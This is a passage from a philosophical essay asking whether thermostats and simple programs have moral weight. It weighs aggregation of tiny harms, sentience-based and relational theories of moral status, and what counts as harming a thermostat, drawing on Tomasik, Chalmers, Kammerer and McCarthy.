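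The philosopher Steve Torrance rejects views of this kind, arguing that his own consciousness is a fact regardless of how anyone else feels about him. Tomasik replies that we can't conclude anything about other minds from this until we say how similar to Torrance's they must be to count as conscious. But once we have said that, whether a thermostat is similar enough depends on the thermostat, not on our sympathies.

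### A billion thermostats

Suppose that we accept a small weight anyway, and that a thermostat in a cold room matters one billionth as much as a person in a cold room. If there are a billion such thermostats, then together they matter as much as one person:

1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1

The result depends entirely on the number we started with.

| Weight of one thermostat | A billion thermostats count as |
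|---|---|
| One millionth of a person | 1,000 people |
| One billionth | 1 person |
| One trillionth | A thousandth of a person |
| Zero | Nobody |

We can't measure which row is right. Tomasik suggests that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a learning program per learning event, but he says he is making up the number. He told Open Philanthropy that one rough way to compare insects with people might be to use their neuron counts, or the square roots of those counts. People have about 86 billion neurons. If we generously treat a thermostat as a single neuron, a billion thermostats count as about a hundredth of a person by the first method and about 3,400 people by the second.

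We may also need to discount a thermostat's emotion twice, first because it is barely an emotion and again because it belongs to a thermostat. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks moral status itself comes in degrees. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Kagan argues that a being could have a higher status than ours, because it could have the psychological capacities that are supposed to give us our status to a superhuman degree. If so, beings with much weaker capacities presumably have a lower status. If each discount multiplies the emotion's weight by a billionth, a billion thermostats together count as a billionth of a person. If a thermostat has none of the relevant capacities, it has no moral status.

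The multiplication also assumes that we may add up tiny harms and weigh the total against a large one. Many ethicists doubt this. Kowalczyk (2024) explains in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* that they would save one person's life rather than any number of people's fingers, but might let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm. They therefore add up smaller harms only when each is close enough in size to the larger one. On this view, no number of cold thermostats could outweigh one person's serious suffering, though enough of them could outweigh a human interest almost as small as theirs.

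To add up the moral weight of thermostats, we also have to count them. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, admits that this is a problem for his own approach, since minds may overlap or contain smaller minds. McCarthy's house had three thermostats, but if the heating system as a whole also has a goal, perhaps we should count four minds.

Someone who thinks that a thing either has feelings or doesn't could instead treat the billionth as the probability that a thermostat has them. Tomasik says his conclusions would then be much the same, and the expected total is still one person. But thermostats of the same design presumably all have feelings or all lack them, so we would almost certainly be harming nobody, with a one-in-a-billion chance of harming a billion victims. It isn't obvious that we should treat this like certain harm to one person, even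 though the expected harm is the same.

Tomasik doesn't rely on the arithmetic alone. He told Open Philanthropy that he finds it unappealing for suffering in fundamental physics to dominate his moral decisions, and that in practice he compromises between several theories. He and Muehlhauser might even make the same decisions if Tomasik treated weights below some minimum as zero. That would be sensible, but he would have to give up the claim that small degrees of emotion always carry some moral weight.

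### Emotions that someone feels

Many philosophers would say that a thermostat has no moral weight because it feels nothing. According to the sentience view, a being matters for its own sake only if it can have experiences or, in a stricter version, pleasant or unpleasant ones. On this view, a functional emotion has no moral weight by itself, however complex it is. Calling a dog's state an emotion is still a good indication that the state matters morally, because dogs probably feel their emotions, but the word is a poor guide to whether a thermostat's state matters.

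In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers supports the broader version with a case in which a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious person or five zombies, which have no experiences. He would save the person. He is less sure about choosing between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong that zombies don't matter.

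He is much more confident that the stricter version is false. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's travel. If he is right, a being can matter as much as we do without feeling any emotion.

This makes it harder to exclude the thermostat. Declan Smithies, who defends the stricter version, describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and does nothing else. Smithies thinks the blob doesn't matter, because we can't make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to think it does matter, at least a little. He also once thought it just possible that a thermostat has experiences. Together, these two views would allow a thermostat to have some moral status even if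 it had no emotion and found nothing unpleasant. But we would still have no reason to keep it warm, because neither view implies that it is better off that way.

### Desires, disruption and doubts about experience

The sentience view also has opponents who think that unfelt states can matter. On one such view, a life goes better when its owner's desires are satisfied, whether or not the owner feels anything. This would give the thermostat a stronger claim to moral weight, since we can describe it as wanting a warmer room. Chalmers accepts that zombies might have desires, but he has the intuition that desires without feelings matter in a conscious creature and not in a zombie. Someone who doesn't share this intuition would need a reason to accept the distinction.

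Carrie Figdor's literalism about psychological words would make the question of moral weight harder to avoid. If a very simple system prefers something in the same sense as a person does, we can't dismiss its preference as a figure of speech. A literalist who wanted to ignore that preference would have to say that some genuine preferences don't matter morally, and explain which ones do.

*Consciousness ain't all that* argues that we should take seriously the idea that a being's moral standing comes from its functional properties, and that experience may contribute relatively little. This wouldn't necessarily give thermostats moral standing, because the functional properties could be demanding. One candidate comes from *From Pain to Suffering*, where the computer scientist Minsky (2005) says he thinks pain becomes suffering when it spreads and disrupts most of a person's other goals. In his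 example, Joan has hurt her knee and is trying to finish a report that she has to deliver the next day. The pain interrupts her work, threatens her trip and eventually stops her from thinking about anything else.

This gives the kind of reason jackmastermind asked for. Joan's suffering is bad for her because it deprives her of other things she cares about, including the freedom to choose what to think about. A cold room can't do this to a thermostat, which has no other goals to lose. But the disruption of goals can't be the only thing that makes pain bad, since a pinprick hurts without ruining anyone's plans. And someone who thinks only felt states matter will say that Joan's lost goals matter because she is conscious.

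François Kammerer raises a more radical objection in *Ethics without sentience*. He argues that if the mind is entirely physical, phenomenal experience either doesn't exist or is quite different from how it seems to us. If it doesn't exist, it can't give anything moral status. If it exists but isn't as it seems, he thinks we have two reasons to doubt that it is especially important.

One reason is that there may be no fact about which animals have experience. Suppose experience in people turns out to be a certain way of broadcasting information around the brain. Other animals will broadcast information in only partly similar ways, and in some cases we will have to decide whether to call the result "experience". Kammerer thinks that a creature's moral status shouldn't depend on such a decision. The other reason concerns how we know that pain is bad. Its badness seems obvious when we attend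 to our own pain, but if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should also be less certain of what it tells us about pain's value. We could then doubt that pain is bad as we can doubt other moral beliefs, which people have sometimes gotten badly wrong. Kammerer mentions that most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery.

A defender of the sentience view could answer that some cases are clear even if others aren't. Kammerer mentions theories on which experience requires widespread broadcasting of information, or representations of one's own mental states. A thermostat has neither, so on those theories it clearly has no experience. Moral status might have unclear cases too, a possibility Kammerer finds unsatisfactory but recognises that some philosophers would accept.

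Kammerer's argument about introspection is harder to answer. Introspection might be wrong about whether pain is physical and still be right that pain is bad, just as someone can be wrong about what is causing her toothache and right that it is getting worse. But Kammerer would reply that we then need a reason to trust introspection about badness. We could point out that people will give up a great deal to end severe pain, and that they don't change their minds when they come to believe that pain is physical. This supports the belief that pain is bad, but it appeals to what people choose, which may suggest that choices and desires are what matter. The debate continues in *Sentientism still under threat* (Kammerer 2024), which responds to Leonard Dung's defence of the sentience view.

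Even if Kammerer is right, the thermostat doesn't gain moral status. He warns against looking for another single property to separate creatures that matter from those that don't. But his argument removes the simplest reason for ignoring thermostats. jackmastermind, who leans towards thinking that phenomenal experience is an illusion, began to worry about the open window from much the same position.

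### Standing that depends on a relationship

We could also decide whether a thermostat matters morally without asking what is inside it. Tomasik describes Mark Coeckelbergh's 2010 proposal that we base moral consideration of robots on relations between humans and other things that depend on and adapt to one another. A robot would receive consideration if it took part in social life. In a 2012 book, David Gunkel objects to approaches that admit animals or machines to the moral community only if they share something with its existing members.

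These proposals describe something real about how we treat things. Suppose a widower talks to the thermostat his wife installed and can't bear to replace it. His feelings give his daughter a good reason not to throw it away, but that reason would disappear if he stopped caring, even though the thermostat would work exactly as before. Chalmers reports that Smithies distinguishes between mattering for one's own sake and mattering because of one's effects on others. The widower has given the thermostat the second kind of importance, and it is hard to see how he could give it the first.

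If relationships could create a claim to moral concern, it seems that ending them could remove it, which would be terrible for a person everyone shuns. A relational theorist might answer that shunning is itself a relationship, and a bad one. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why shunning a person is bad while ignoring a thermostat is harmless. The obvious explanation is that the person minds, or has needs and plans that other people are ignoring. These facts were true of the person before anyone formed a relationship with them.

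The theorist might instead say that what counts is mutual dependence, which we can't create or abolish by changing our attitudes. A household does depend on its thermostat, whether or not anyone is fond of it. But a standard thermostat follows the same rule whoever lives in the house, so only the household adapts. Tomasik objects that the relational approach gives less weight to the vast numbers of programs that might suffer unseen in industrial computing centres. If such programs can suffer, it would be strange for their suffering to matter less because nobody has interacted with them.

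### What would count as harming a thermostat

Anyone who gives thermostats some moral weight still needs to know what is good or bad for them. This is unclear even in the most obvious case of harm, where the room stays below the set point. If someone leaves a window open on a winter night, a thermostat set to 20°C never reaches its goal, but it also performs its function all night by keeping the heating on.

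*What are suffering subroutines*, on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses the same puzzle for a program that finds the shortest route between two places. The program nearly always succeeds, so we might call it happy. For almost all of its running time it hasn't succeeded yet, so we might call it unhappy, except that it is also making steady progress. The page suggests giving each interpretation a value, multiplying that by how plausible the interpretation is, and adding the results. Suppose that frustration is worth −100 and successful activity +100, and that each description of the thermostat has a plausibility of one in a million:

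(−100 × 0.000001) + (100 × 0.000001) = 0

The total for a billion thermostats is also zero. If we treat frustration as slightly more plausible, the open window counts as harming them all, and if we treat it as slightly less plausible, as benefiting them. So we are unsure both how much a cold thermostat matters and whether the cold is bad for it.

Switching the thermostat off is no easier to judge. The same page treats stopping a computer process before it finishes as frustrating the process's goal. However, the thermostat's goal concerns the room, not its own survival. If only frustration is bad, switching off a thermostat in a freezing house is a kindness, because it ends the frustration. Cutting the wires to the furnace and leaving the thermostat on would be crueller, since McCarthy would say that it still knew the room was too cold. Yet nobody expects an electrician who has disconnected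 a furnace to switch off the thermostat for the thermostat's sake.

The strangest way to satisfy a thermostat is to change its setting. If the room is at 18°C, turning the dial down from 20°C to 18°C works at once and saves fuel. We would object if someone made a shivering person want less warmth instead of giving her a blanket, because the cold can damage her body and the new desire may conflict with her other wishes and plans. Nothing about the thermostat makes 20°C a better setting for it than 18°C, and only the people in the house have a reason to prefer one to the other. We could meet any duty to a thermostat by turning its dial, so the duty would hardly ever stop us from doing what we wanted.

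McCarthy seems not to have thought that having a goal gives a machine any moral claim. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, where he ascribes a goal to the thermostat, he also doubts that we should ever build machines that could legitimately have rights. This is cautious advice, especially if we might owe such machines something without knowing what, but it concerns future machines, and thermostats are already in use. For research on learning programs, Tomasik borrows a principle from the ethics of animal experiments: replace anything that might suffer with something less like a creature that has emotions. A householder could apply this principle by replacing the thermostat with a timer. A timer has no goal for the cold to frustrate, but the people in the house would be too hot or too cold more often.
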